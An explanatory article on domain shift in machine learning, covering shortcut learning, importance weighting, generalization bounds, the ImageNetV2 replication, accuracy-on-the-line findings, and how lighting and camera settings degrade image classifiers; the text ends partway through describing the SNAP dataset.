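# Domain shift in machine learning: why changes in lighting, camera angle or image style degrade model performance

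## What domain shift is and why training does not prevent it

Domain shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it is later used on. For example, the same chair could appear in four pictures: a photograph from the front in daylight, the same view in a dim room, a photograph from the side, and a cartoon. Most people would easily name the chair in all four. A model trained on daylight photographs may get the first picture right and any of the others wrong, even though the task is the same.

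A domain is a source of data with its own typical appearance, such as photographs, cartoons or slides from one hospital. The training data come from the source domain, and the different data on which people then use or test the model come from the target domain. A distribution describes how often each possible input turns up, and with which label. Data from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution, and data from another distribution are out-of-distribution. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) formally defines a domain as a distribution over inputs together with a rule that gives each input its label. In one of its examples, a spam filter learns from the email of a group of current users and is then used by a new user, who receives quite different email, although all of them more or less agree on what spam is.

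### What can change between two domains

Here x is an input, such as an image, and y is its label. P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each label occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not; "covariates" is the statistical term for input variables. Amos Storkey gives an example in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela et al., 2009). A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but not the risk of lung cancer for a given smoking habit. In label shift, P(y) changes but the inputs within each class look the same. Spam might grow from a tenth of all email to half, for example, while individual spam messages look much as before. In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input has a different correct label, as when an office decides to start counting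 newsletters as spam.

Storkey uses "domain shift" narrowly, to mean a change in measurement. The thing being measured stays the same, but the instrument that turns it into data changes, as when a camera moves from a well-lit place to a badly lit one. The term is now commonly used more broadly, for any difference between the source and target distributions while the task stays the same, a meaning that covers both his case and the cartoon.

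Classifying the chair pictures as plain covariate shift relies on human knowledge that a chair is a chair in any style, which photographs alone cannot supply. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the source domain's P(y|x) has a definite value only for inputs that can occur in that domain. If the source contains no cartoons, its data do not determine a cartoon's label, and the usual measure of concept shift, an average difference between the two domains' labelling rules, can take any value. The paper instead matches source inputs with nearby target inputs and compares the labels within each pair.

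### The kinds of model

Researchers have looked for domain shift in models with very different inputs and outputs. An ImageNet classifier assigns an image one of 1,000 class names. It is trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled web photographs that was long the standard for training and testing image classifiers. CLIP models are trained on web images and their captions, and they classify an image by choosing the best match from several written descriptions. A multimodal language model accepts images and text and answers in text. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, so its errors are physical, such as a missed grasp.

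These models learn from very different amounts and varieties of data, which strongly affects how often they receive unfamiliar inputs. But each is trained to map inputs to outputs on a particular distribution, which is why domain shift can degrade its performance.

### Why low training error guarantees little elsewhere

Training adjusts a model until its average error on the source examples is low. To check that the model has not just memorised them, developers hold back a random part of the data and test on that. If the error is low on enough held-back examples, statistical theory guarantees that it will probably be low on further examples from the same distribution. The guarantee does not cover examples from a different distribution.

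Shai Ben-David gives an extreme case in his chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label depends only on the hundredth decimal digit. The source domain contains only numbers labelled 1, and the target domain contains only numbers labelled 0. Both sets are spread so finely over the interval that no threshold can tell them apart. A model that always predicts 1 is right on every source input and wrong on every target input. The labelling rule is the same in both domains, so this is covariate shift in the strict sense. The example is contrived, but it shows that an unchanged labelling rule and similar-looking data are not enough to ensure that a model works in a new domain.

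A common form of this problem is shortcut learning, in which a model learns to rely on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the target domain. For a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers put the shapes in other places, because it had learned location instead of shape.

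At least three rules fit those training pictures: classify by outline, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. All three also work on held-back pictures from the same distribution, so testing on those pictures cannot show which rule the network learned. That requires a test that breaks the link between cue and label, for instance by varying the size of the shapes. Nothing in the training data shows that the researchers wanted the network to use the outline. The network's design matters too. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the image, could not have learned the location rule.

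Animals do this too. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were in fact using the smell of the paint.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets do not fix this through size alone. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a dataset with ten times as many photographs of cows will still show most of them on grass.

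### An example with two cues

A simple example shows how relying on a shortcut can be the best possible solution to the training problem. Suppose a model must tell cows from camels, which are equally common, using two cues. The animal's shape indicates the right answer 80% of the time, because some animals are far away or half hidden. The background, grass or sand, indicates the right answer 95% of the time. The cues are independent given the label, so an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the other. In the target domain, shape is as reliable as before, but the background is right only 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

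| Shape | Background | Share of training images | Share of target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 76% | 40% |
| right | wrong | 4% | 40% |
| wrong | right | 19% | 10% |
| wrong | wrong | 1% | 10% |

The shape and background cues conflict in 23% of the training images, and the background is right in 19 of every 23 conflicts. When the cues agree, they give the same prediction, so the best predictor always follows the background. It scores 95%, while following shape would score 80%. A training process that rewards accuracy should therefore favor the background.

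In the target domain, the same predictor is 50% accurate, which is no better than chance, while shape alone would still give 80%. The model is also overconfident there. On images where the cues conflict, the training data support about 83% confidence in the background, but in the target domain the background is right on only 20% of such images.

Domain shift is different from overfitting, in which a model memorises accidental details of its training sample. The 95% is the model's true accuracy on the source distribution, so testing it on more data from that distribution would give about the same figure.

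The type of shift depends on whether x is the full image or only the background cue. For the full image, this is covariate shift, because the correct label for a cow on sand is still "cow". But the relation between the background cue and the label has changed, from 95% to 50%, and for a model that relies on that cue, this has the same effect as concept shift. Real networks combine far more than two cues, and finding out which ones they favour (surface texture, for example) requires measurement.

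### Reweighting the training data

If the source and target contain the same kinds of input in different proportions, one could count some training examples more than others. Hidetoshi Shimodaira worked out how in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Each training input gets the weight

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

so that an input ten times as common in the target as in the source counts ten times. The justification is short. The average loss in the target domain is the sum, over all inputs, of p_target(x) times the loss at x. Multiply and divide each term by p_source(x), and the sum becomes p_source(x) times w(x) times the loss, which is a weighted average over source data. The step assumes covariate shift, since every label in the calculation comes from the source.

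Reweighting works well in the cow and camel example. Training images with a misleading background get a weight of 50/5, or 10, and the rest get 50/95, or about 0.53. The misleading 5% then make up half the total weight, so the background predicts the animal correctly only 50% of the time in the weighted data, and the best predictor uses shape instead. However, giving so much weight to so few images adds noise. By the standard formula for effective sample size, 1,000 training images weighted this way are equivalent to about 190 unweighted ones.

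In another chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Takafumi Kanamori and Shimodaira fit a straight line to 100 noisy points from the curve y = −x + x³, with training inputs centred on 0.5 and target inputs centred on 0. With plenty of data, the best line has a slope of +0.5 for the training inputs and about −0.73 for the target inputs, so an ordinary fit to the training data slopes the wrong way for the target data. Their weighted fit was close to a line fitted directly to target data.

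Weighting helps there because the model is too simple. A straight line cannot follow the whole curve, so the weights move its errors to where they matter less. Shimodaira showed that when the model can express the true relation, equal weights are best in large samples. Storkey goes further and sees the benefit of weighting as computational, since the modeller does not have to describe regions that contain no target data.

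For many of the shifts that people care about, the method fails before any of this matters, because the domains do not overlap. Overlap means that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. If the source contains only photographs and the target only cartoons, p_source(x) is zero for every cartoon and the ratio is undefined. In practice, the training set has no cartoons to give extra weight to. Similarly, if the background had been right in 100% of the training images instead of 95%, there would have been no cow on sand to count ten times. Slight overlap helps little, because a handful of images with enormous weights would then largely determine what the model learns.

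Weighting training examples to correct for shift may have little lasting effect on deep networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks on 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog pictures, weighting one class over the other by factors of up to 256. Early in training, the weights clearly affected how many pictures the network labelled as dogs, but the effect was gone after 1,000 passes through the data. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, where each model was a majority vote over nine random starts. Among individual networks that differed only in their random start, 78% agreed. The weights probably lose their effect because a large network can classify every training example correctly, which leaves no errors on one class to trade for errors on the other. A penalty on large network parameters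 restored part of the effect, but the strength of the effect then depended on the size of the penalty, which has no obvious connection with the shift.

Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, not individual inputs by their density, so their result bears only indirectly on Shimodaira's weights, but the same reasoning seems to apply. A network with spare capacity might memorise the few cows on sand, however heavily they are weighted, and keep using the background for everything else. A later replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found that the weights' influence fades as training continues.

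### A bound on the error in the target domain

Ben-David and colleagues asked what one can promise about the target domain without assuming that the labelling rule stays the same. Their answer is an inequality that holds for every model h in a given class of models:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is the ordinary error rate on the source distribution. The divergence measures how different the two sets of inputs are, but only in ways that matter to this class of models. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and half the divergence is the largest difference between those fractions over all pairs of models. The divergence requires no labels, and one can estimate a closely related quantity by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The less accurate the best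 such classifier is, the closer the domains are. With finite samples, the theorem has a further term, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows. Finally, λ is the error of the best joint predictor, the model in the class with the lowest sum of source and target error. If λ is large, no model in the class does well in both domains, and learning from the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good target model.

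Ben-David's decimal-digit puzzle shows why λ is necessary. The source error is 0, the divergence is nearly 0, and every threshold rule's errors in the two domains add up to 1, so λ accounts for all of the failure.

In the cows and camels example, the bound holds but ranks the models in the wrong order. Suppose the class contains only two models, one that classifies by shape and one that classifies by background. They disagree on 23% of source images and 50% of target images, so half the divergence is 27 points. The best joint predictor is the shape model, with 20% error in each domain, so λ is 40%. The bound on target error is 5 + 27 + 40 = 72% for the background model, whose true target error is 50%, and 20 + 27 + 40 = 87% for the shape model, whose true target error is 20%. The divergence and λ are the same for every model in the class, so the bound ranks them by source error alone, and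 choosing the model with the lower bound would select the one that relies on the shortcut.

This bound is therefore of little use to a practitioner who wants to know whether a model will work in a particular new place. Measuring λ takes labels from the target domain, and someone who has those can measure the target error directly. The divergence is a maximum over all pairs of models, which nobody can compute for a large neural network. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, point out that approximations fall below the true maximum, so a bound calculated from them is no longer guaranteed to hold. They listed 25 published bounds of this kind and found that none of the original papers had computed its whole bound.

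Breitholtz and Johansson then computed four bounds themselves, on handwritten digits and on chest X-rays. All four came out above 1, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Some fell to useful values once the researchers used part of the training data to set the starting point of the analysis. The tightest of these still needed target labels. The tightest that did not need them relied on importance weights, which require the source and target data to overlap. The researchers had created that overlap by mixing images from both collections into the source, so the guarantee depended on the training data already including some of the kinds of images the model would be used on later.

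*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) shows that a different training objective can remove the source-error term from a bound of this type, apart from a small remainder. The bound still contains a divergence and λ, and λ is unavoidable in the worst case. Better mathematics alone therefore seems unable to solve this part of the problem; someone has to know something about the target domain or test the model there.

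### Three ways to state a loss

The same loss of accuracy can sound mild or alarming depending on how it is reported. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% in the source domain to 80% in the target domain. The drop is 15 percentage points, and the relative loss is 15/95, or about 16%. The error rate, however, quadruples from 5% to 20%.

All three figures are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. A hospital that must deal with every wrong result needs to know that errors have quadrupled, which the 16% figure does not show. The same drop in points also gives different relative figures when the starting accuracy changes. A fall from 60% to 45% is again 15 points, but it is a relative loss of 25%, and errors rise by a little over a third. A drop is therefore hard to interpret without the starting accuracy. Comparing two models is harder still, because a model that is better on ordinary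 images is usually better on shifted ones too. For that purpose researchers use effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy after a shift exceeds the level predicted from its accuracy on ordinary images.

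## A repeated ImageNet test and what it predicts

Domain shift can appear even when researchers try hard to avoid it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second ImageNet test set using the same procedure as the first. A model should score about the same on both, apart from chance variation, but every model they tested scored clearly lower on the new images.

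### Rebuilding the test set

The makers of ImageNet gathered candidate photographs from Flickr and similar sites, then paid online workers to pick out those that showed a given class. Recht and colleagues repeated both steps, searching Flickr for photographs from about the same period and showing workers grids of 48 candidates with a definition of the class. At least ten workers judged each image. The fraction who picked it is the image's selection frequency, a rough measure of how clearly it shows its class.

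The researchers also put some of the original test images into the grids so that they could measure selection frequencies for both old and new images. They then chose ten new images per class to match the old images' distribution of selection frequencies. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures would come from that range. After the team removed wrongly labelled images, the new test set, ImageNetV2, contained 10,000 photographs.

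Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. The table shows four of them, from AlexNet, an early network, to the most accurate one available in 2018.

| Model | Original test set | ImageNetV2 | Drop in points | Rank on original | Rank on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
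| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |

Chance cannot explain drops of this size, because the sampling error with 10,000 images is only about one point. Another suspect was overuse of the original test set. For almost ten years, researchers had been choosing designs by their scores on the same images, and this could have favoured designs that happened to suit those images. In that case the newest models, which came out of the most rounds of such choices, should have lost the most. They actually lost slightly less. A straight line summarises the results well, with both accuracies in per cent:

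new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original test set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that overuse of the original test set had caused an equal drop in accuracy for every model, but they thought the new images probably differed from the original ones.

They also showed how much the choice of images matters by making two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, with higher selection frequencies. On ImageNetV2, where the average selection frequency was 0.73, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. It was only 3.2 points lower on a set with an average frequency of 0.85, and 2.1 points higher on a set with an average of 0.93. Although the labels in all three sets were correct, the choice of set changed average accuracy by about 14 points, which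 is as large as the range across nearly all the convolutional networks in the study.

### A bias in the matching

The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in these measurements, so the ImageNetV2 images seemed, if anything, slightly clearer. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the ImageNetV2 images were less clear than the originals, and that the matching procedure had hidden this.

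They explain the problem with coins. Suppose one pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and another contains fair coins. Someone wants to pick coins from the fair pile that match the rigged ones, so they flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that land heads every time. About one in a thousand fair coins will. On those ten flips, the chosen coins look just like the rigged ones, but ten more flips would show the difference.

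The Flickr pool contained many unclear pictures, and some of them got a high selection frequency by luck because only about ten workers had judged each one. The original ImageNet pictures had already been filtered for clarity, so a high selection frequency was more likely to be accurate for them. Engstrom and colleagues calculated the size of this effect in a simplified model. With ten workers per image and their illustrative distributions, the matched set is equivalent to a mixture of 71% images from a set as clear as the original and 29% from the unfiltered pool.

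To measure the real effect, they had 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. They then estimated how accurate the models would be on ImageNetV2 if its images were as clear as the original ones. By this estimate, the average drop shrinks from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5. The figure depends on the statistical method: the drop is 5.7 points with the uncorrected 40-worker frequencies and 4.6 with a standard correction for small samples. The slope of the line also falls from 1.13 to 1.01, which removes the evidence that better models lose less.

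The correction changes the explanation for the drop, but the models still made those errors. A change in how clearly photographs show their subjects is itself a domain shift that could easily happen in practice. The drop would reflect less badly on the models, though, if people also found the new images harder.

### How people did on both sets

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, compared 72 models with five people, all of them co-authors. About 18% of the original test images have more than one correct label. A photograph of a desk may also show a screen and a coffee mug, but the usual scoring accepts only "desk". When the researchers accepted any correct label, the models' accuracy dropped by 5 to 8 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the usual 11, so part of the usual drop seems to come from images with several valid labels. *Leveraging Human-Machine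 Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), a later relabelling of ImageNetV2, also found that models do consistently better on images with a single label.

The five people practised on other ImageNet pictures, because the classes include 118 breeds of dog and many similar animals. They then labelled a shuffled mix of 1,000 images from each test set, and could consult a written guide and 100 example images per class. They took a median of 26 seconds per image.

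The five people's accuracy on the original images ranged from 91.9% to 97.3%. On ImageNetV2, four of them scored less than one point lower and the fifth scored half a point higher. ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 84.2% to 75.7%, and the best model fell from 95.5% to 89.6%. With 1,000 images per set, a human loss of one or two points would be hard to detect, but a five-point loss would probably have shown up.

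Three of the five had seen the test images while reviewing the labels, but then avoided them for at least six months. The other two had never seen the images, and their results were just as stable.

Crowd workers picked the ImageNetV2 images less often than the original ImageNet images, but trained people with time to think named the objects in both sets equally well. The ImageNetV2 images therefore seem to contain enough information to identify the object, and models from 2020 and earlier were worse at using it when the object was less obvious.

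### Why separately collected datasets differ

To match the original ImageNet, Recht and colleagues took images from the same website and a similar period, and gave workers the same instructions. Datasets usually differ in all three, and a model can easily detect the differences. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros showed this with an experiment called "Name That Dataset". They mixed images from 12 well-known datasets and trained a classifier to tell which dataset each image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing.

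Every step of collection can leave such traces, from choosing a website and writing search terms to deciding which pictures are good enough. The age of the pictures matters too. Recht and colleagues point out that cars and mobile phones look different now from those in datasets made in the late 2000s.

Neural networks can tell even large, varied datasets apart. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with three huge collections of web images and a modern network. The network identified the right collection for 84.7% of new images, against 33% for guessing. Its accuracy on new images rose with the number of training images, which suggests that it had learned general differences between the collections and had not just memorised pictures. Researchers have since used the same test on many other kinds of data, including driving scenes, licence plates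 and 15 public collections of brain scans (*What Are We Really Measuring?*, 2026).

This is essentially how one estimates the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. But an object classifier trained on one dataset may still work on another even when the score is high. The network might recognise a collection by its typical image sharpness, for example, which may have little effect on another network's ability to recognise a chair. To find out whether a difference matters, one has to test the object classifier itself.

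### Accuracy on the line

The stable ranking on ImageNetV2 suggests that practitioners can choose the model with the best ordinary accuracy, since it will probably also be the best after a shift. Two large studies tested how widely this holds.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models. For standard models, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, with an r² of 1.00 after rounding. (An r² of 1 means the points lie exactly on a line, and 0 means a line explains none of the variation.) The r² was 0.95 even for ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed from unusual angles. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, went beyond ImageNet and trained more than 3,000 models. They found an r² of 0.98 for satellite images from later years,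 and 0.88 for wildlife photographs from new cameras for models first trained on ImageNet.

Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images, often fell on the same line as neural networks. Training for longer or on more images from the same source moved a model along the line but not above it.

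This relationship is much more regular than the theory requires. A bound like Ben-David and colleagues' limits how far accuracy can fall, but within that limit, two models with the same ordinary accuracy could perform very differently in the target domain, and sometimes they do. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue slides and tested them on slides from a new hospital. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new slides. The relationship was also weak for some artificial distortions, such as certain kinds of random noise.

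Recht and colleagues suggest a simple way in which a line could arise. Suppose that every image has a difficulty and every model has a skill, and a model's chance of being right depends only on its skill minus the difficulty. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a model with skill s has accuracy

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A harder test set changes μ and perhaps σ, but not s. If one undoes Φ by plotting accuracies on what statisticians call a probit scale, the models therefore fall on a straight line. For example, if the new images are harder by an amount that takes an 80% model down to 69%, and σ stays the same, a 60% model will fall to 46% and a 90% model to 82%. The better models lose fewer points although the images became harder by the same amount for all of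 them.

Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. Its main assumption is that a more skilled model has a better chance on every image. The assumption fails if some models get their high ordinary accuracy from a shortcut that can make them worse on some target images.

### Effective robustness

A model may score well on shifted images just because it is highly accurate on ordinary ones. Taori and colleagues give an example with two models. One model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, and the other's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate after the shift, but it has lost 14 points while the first has lost 5.

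To separate the two things, they define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test set, and β(acc₁) is the acc₂ that the line predicts for a standard model whose ordinary test accuracy is acc₁.

For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues' formula can serve as β. Suppose model A scores 76% on the original test set and 67% on ImageNetV2. The formula predicts 1.11 × 76 − 20.2 = 64.2%, so A's effective robustness is +2.8 points. Suppose model B scores 82% and 70%. The formula predicts 70.8% for B, so its effective robustness is −0.8 points. B is more accurate on both test sets, but A loses less accuracy than a typical model with its original accuracy would.

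A model with an effective robustness of zero still loses as much accuracy as is typical for models with its ordinary accuracy, and that loss can be large. A typical model with 76% ordinary accuracy loses 11.8 points on ImageNetV2, so model A would need an effective robustness of +11.8 points to lose nothing.

The models that Taori and colleagues tested fell far short of that. Most techniques meant to make models robust gave no benefit on natural shifts, even if they helped with artificial distortions. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small: 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000, and 1.5 points for networks trained on a billion Instagram images. More data didn't always help, as one network trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line. These models date from 2020 or earlier. CLIP models later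 rose much further above such lines, though on drawings part of their advantage came from drawings in the training data.

A model can also have high effective robustness and still be less accurate on shifted images than an ordinary model. Some networks in the study were trained to withstand tiny, deliberate changes to pixels. On a test that looks for errors among similar video frames, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than an ordinary ResNet-50. They were above the line only because their accuracy on unshifted images had fallen so far. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also checking whether a technique raises accuracy on the shifted images.

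### Whether these tests can reveal shortcuts

In most of these tests, the models with the highest ordinary accuracy also did best after a shift. Accuracy on the line therefore looks like evidence against shortcuts, since models that gained ordinary accuracy by relying on cues that fail elsewhere should often do worst after a shift. However, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the tests may not include the shifts that would expose a shortcut.

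The cows and camels example shows how this can happen. The background model beat the shape model in the source domain, 95% to 80%, but lost in the target domain, 50% to 80%, which exposed the shortcut. If the background were instead right for 90% of the target images, the background model would score 90% and the shape model would still score 80%. The ranking would then be the same in both domains, as accuracy on the line would predict, and the background model would score higher on the test despite ignoring the animal. In this example, the ranking reverses only if the background is right for less than 80% of the target images.

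A test can therefore expose a shortcut only if the cue becomes much less reliable in the target domain, or even points the other way. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, states a similar condition. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues show that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift meets their conditions, but most of the leading test sets they examined still show it. ImageNetV2 seems especially unlikely to expose shortcuts, since its makers tried to keep everything the same as in the original. For example, if most cows on Flickr stand on grass, most cows in both test sets will too.

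Relying on a cue that keeps working in new places may be acceptable when only average accuracy matters, but in medicine it can still harm patients. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model meant to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment, and the model learned to look for the tube. Such a model could do well on average at another hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

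Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for groups of this kind within existing test sets. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, then used an algorithm to search the target data for a subset on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. In one case, they trained models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 across the whole fifth collection, but −0.60 on a subset with about three quarters of its images. For example, models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs.

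An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation might find one by chance, so the researchers checked the result on models not used in the search. The negative correlation remained, even when the two groups of models had different kinds of architecture. Random subsets showed a strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the algorithm had not just collected difficult images.

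The largest of these subsets in each dataset made up 75% of the chest X-rays, about half of a set of online comments, 25% of a set of wildlife photographs and 6% of a set of sketches. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best model on average could be the worst one for 6 to 75% of the new data. That is possible, but the correlations don't establish it, because the threshold for these subsets was a correlation of −0.3, which accounts for only 9% of the variation between models. The best model overall could still be about average on a subset that meets this threshold.

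The same study tested vision-language models, which classified the images without any training on the task. Models that were more accurate on the ordinary images also tended to be more accurate on the selected subsets, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against treating this as proof that such models avoid shortcuts. The researchers had not trained these models on a source domain, so both groups of images may have been unlike their training data. Or both may have been in that data, since many of the datasets are public.

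## The same objects under different lighting and camera settings

ImageNetV2 differed from the original test set because it contained different photographs of different objects. A photograph can also change a great deal when the object stays in place and only the lighting or camera settings change.

### How a photograph forms

Light falls on a surface, and the surface reflects part of it towards the camera. The fraction it reflects is its reflectance, which is around 0.8 for white paper and 0.05 for black cloth. The lens collects some of the reflected light, the sensor turns it into an electrical signal, and the camera's software turns the signal into pixel values. Leaving the software aside, each pixel is roughly

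pixel value = k × R × E × t × S / N²

Here R is the reflectance of the surface and the only term that is a property of the object. E is the light falling on the surface, t is the time the shutter stays open, and S is the sensor's sensitivity setting, known as ISO. N is the f-number, which is larger when the lens opening, or aperture, is smaller. The constant k depends on the camera.

Camera settings also have side effects, as *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes. A higher ISO can add noise, a longer shutter time blurs anything that moves, and a wider aperture keeps less of the scene in focus. Two equally bright photographs can therefore differ in noise and sharpness.

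Suppose three neighbouring pixels fall on a mug with reflectances of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and all the other factors multiply to 200. A jug in the same place has reflectances of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5.

| Photograph | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, full light | 160 | 120 | 80 |
| Jug, full light | 140 | 140 | 100 |
| Jug, half light | 70 | 70 | 50 |

Replacing the mug with the jug changes each pixel by 20. Halving the light on the jug changes the pixels by 63 on average. The dim photograph of the jug differs from the bright photograph of the mug by an average of 57, so a program that compared the dim photograph with the two bright ones pixel by pixel would call the jug a mug. Cameras also apply a tone curve to the signal. A typical curve makes all these differences smaller but leaves them in the same order.

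Moving a distant lamp from straight in front of a matte surface to 60 degrees off to the side halves the light the surface receives, because that light is proportional to the cosine of its angle from the perpendicular to the surface.

If the whole scene dims evenly, software can undo the change by dividing every pixel by the average. But moving a lamp brightens some parts of an object and darkens others, and no single division corrects that. In 1997, Yael Adini, Yael Moses and Shimon Ullman found that changing the direction of the light usually altered a picture of a face more than replacing the face with another person's did. They also tried several ways of processing the pictures meant to remove the effect of lighting, such as keeping only the edges, but none was sufficient by itself. People recognized faces considerably better under the same conditions.

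### When the image no longer contains the answer

In the dim photograph of the jug, the pixels are still in the ratio 7:7:5, so a good enough model could recognise it. Other changes in light can make the jug impossible to tell from the mug. Ordinary image files store values from 0 to 255, and anything brighter becomes 255. With four times the original light, every pixel of both objects would exceed that limit, and both would become identical white patches. With a hundredth of the light, the mug's pixels would round to 2, 1 and 1 and the jug's to 1, 1 and 1, a difference that the sensor's noise would easily hide.

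A model that can't recognise a jug in a dim photograph, where the jug is still visible, has failed to generalise. If overexposure has reduced the jug to white patches, even the best possible model can only guess, perhaps with help from the rest of the scene. Experiments that vary the exposure widely include both kinds of photograph, so their average accuracy partly depends on how many of the second kind the researchers kept.

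### Photographing ImageNet pictures again

Baek, Park and colleagues displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with the ceiling lamps on and off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. For the 1,000 pictures in its test set, they used all 27 combinations of three ISO values, three shutter times and three apertures, and took five more shots with automatic exposure. By the formula above, the brightest combination gives about 160,000 times the signal of the darkest.

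ResNet-50 was 86.3% accurate on the original pictures. Its accuracy averaged 50.2% over the 27 manual settings and was 32.2% with automatic exposure. A large CLIP model was much more accurate, at 94.7% on the originals, 77.6% on average over the manual settings and 79.1% with automatic exposure. Automatic exposure is designed to make pictures that look good to people, but eight of the eleven models were less accurate with it than they were on average over the manual settings.

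The camera's settings affected accuracy far more than the lamps did. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 scored 79.0% on photographs from its five best settings and 4.5% on those from its five worst. Turning the lamps off changed its accuracy under automatic exposure by 4.4 points. At a fixed manual setting, switching the lamps on or off changed a model's accuracy by up to 18.2 points. The lamps probably had less effect than they would on ordinary objects, because the photographs were of a screen, which gives off its own light.

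A later dataset from the same group, ImageNet-ES Diverse, fills that gap with photographs of objects that do not give off light, taken under six lighting arrangements. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with automatic exposure, 12 models averaged 59.8% accuracy on the screen photographs and 34.2% on the new ones. On the new photographs, automatic exposure did at least beat random settings, which gave 21.4%. Fast shutter speeds suited the lit screen but produced poor photographs of these objects, because the effect of a shutter speed depends on how much light is available.

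### Real objects, with people as a comparison

For *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) placed two to five real objects of the same kind, such as cups or keyboards, on a table in a blacked-out room. Two LED panels provided either 1,000 lux, about as bright as an overcast day, or 10 lux, which is closer to twilight. They photographed each of 100 scenes using the combinations of 18 shutter speeds, seven ISO values and five apertures. They then discarded photographs that were more than 95% pure black or pure white, which left 37,558.

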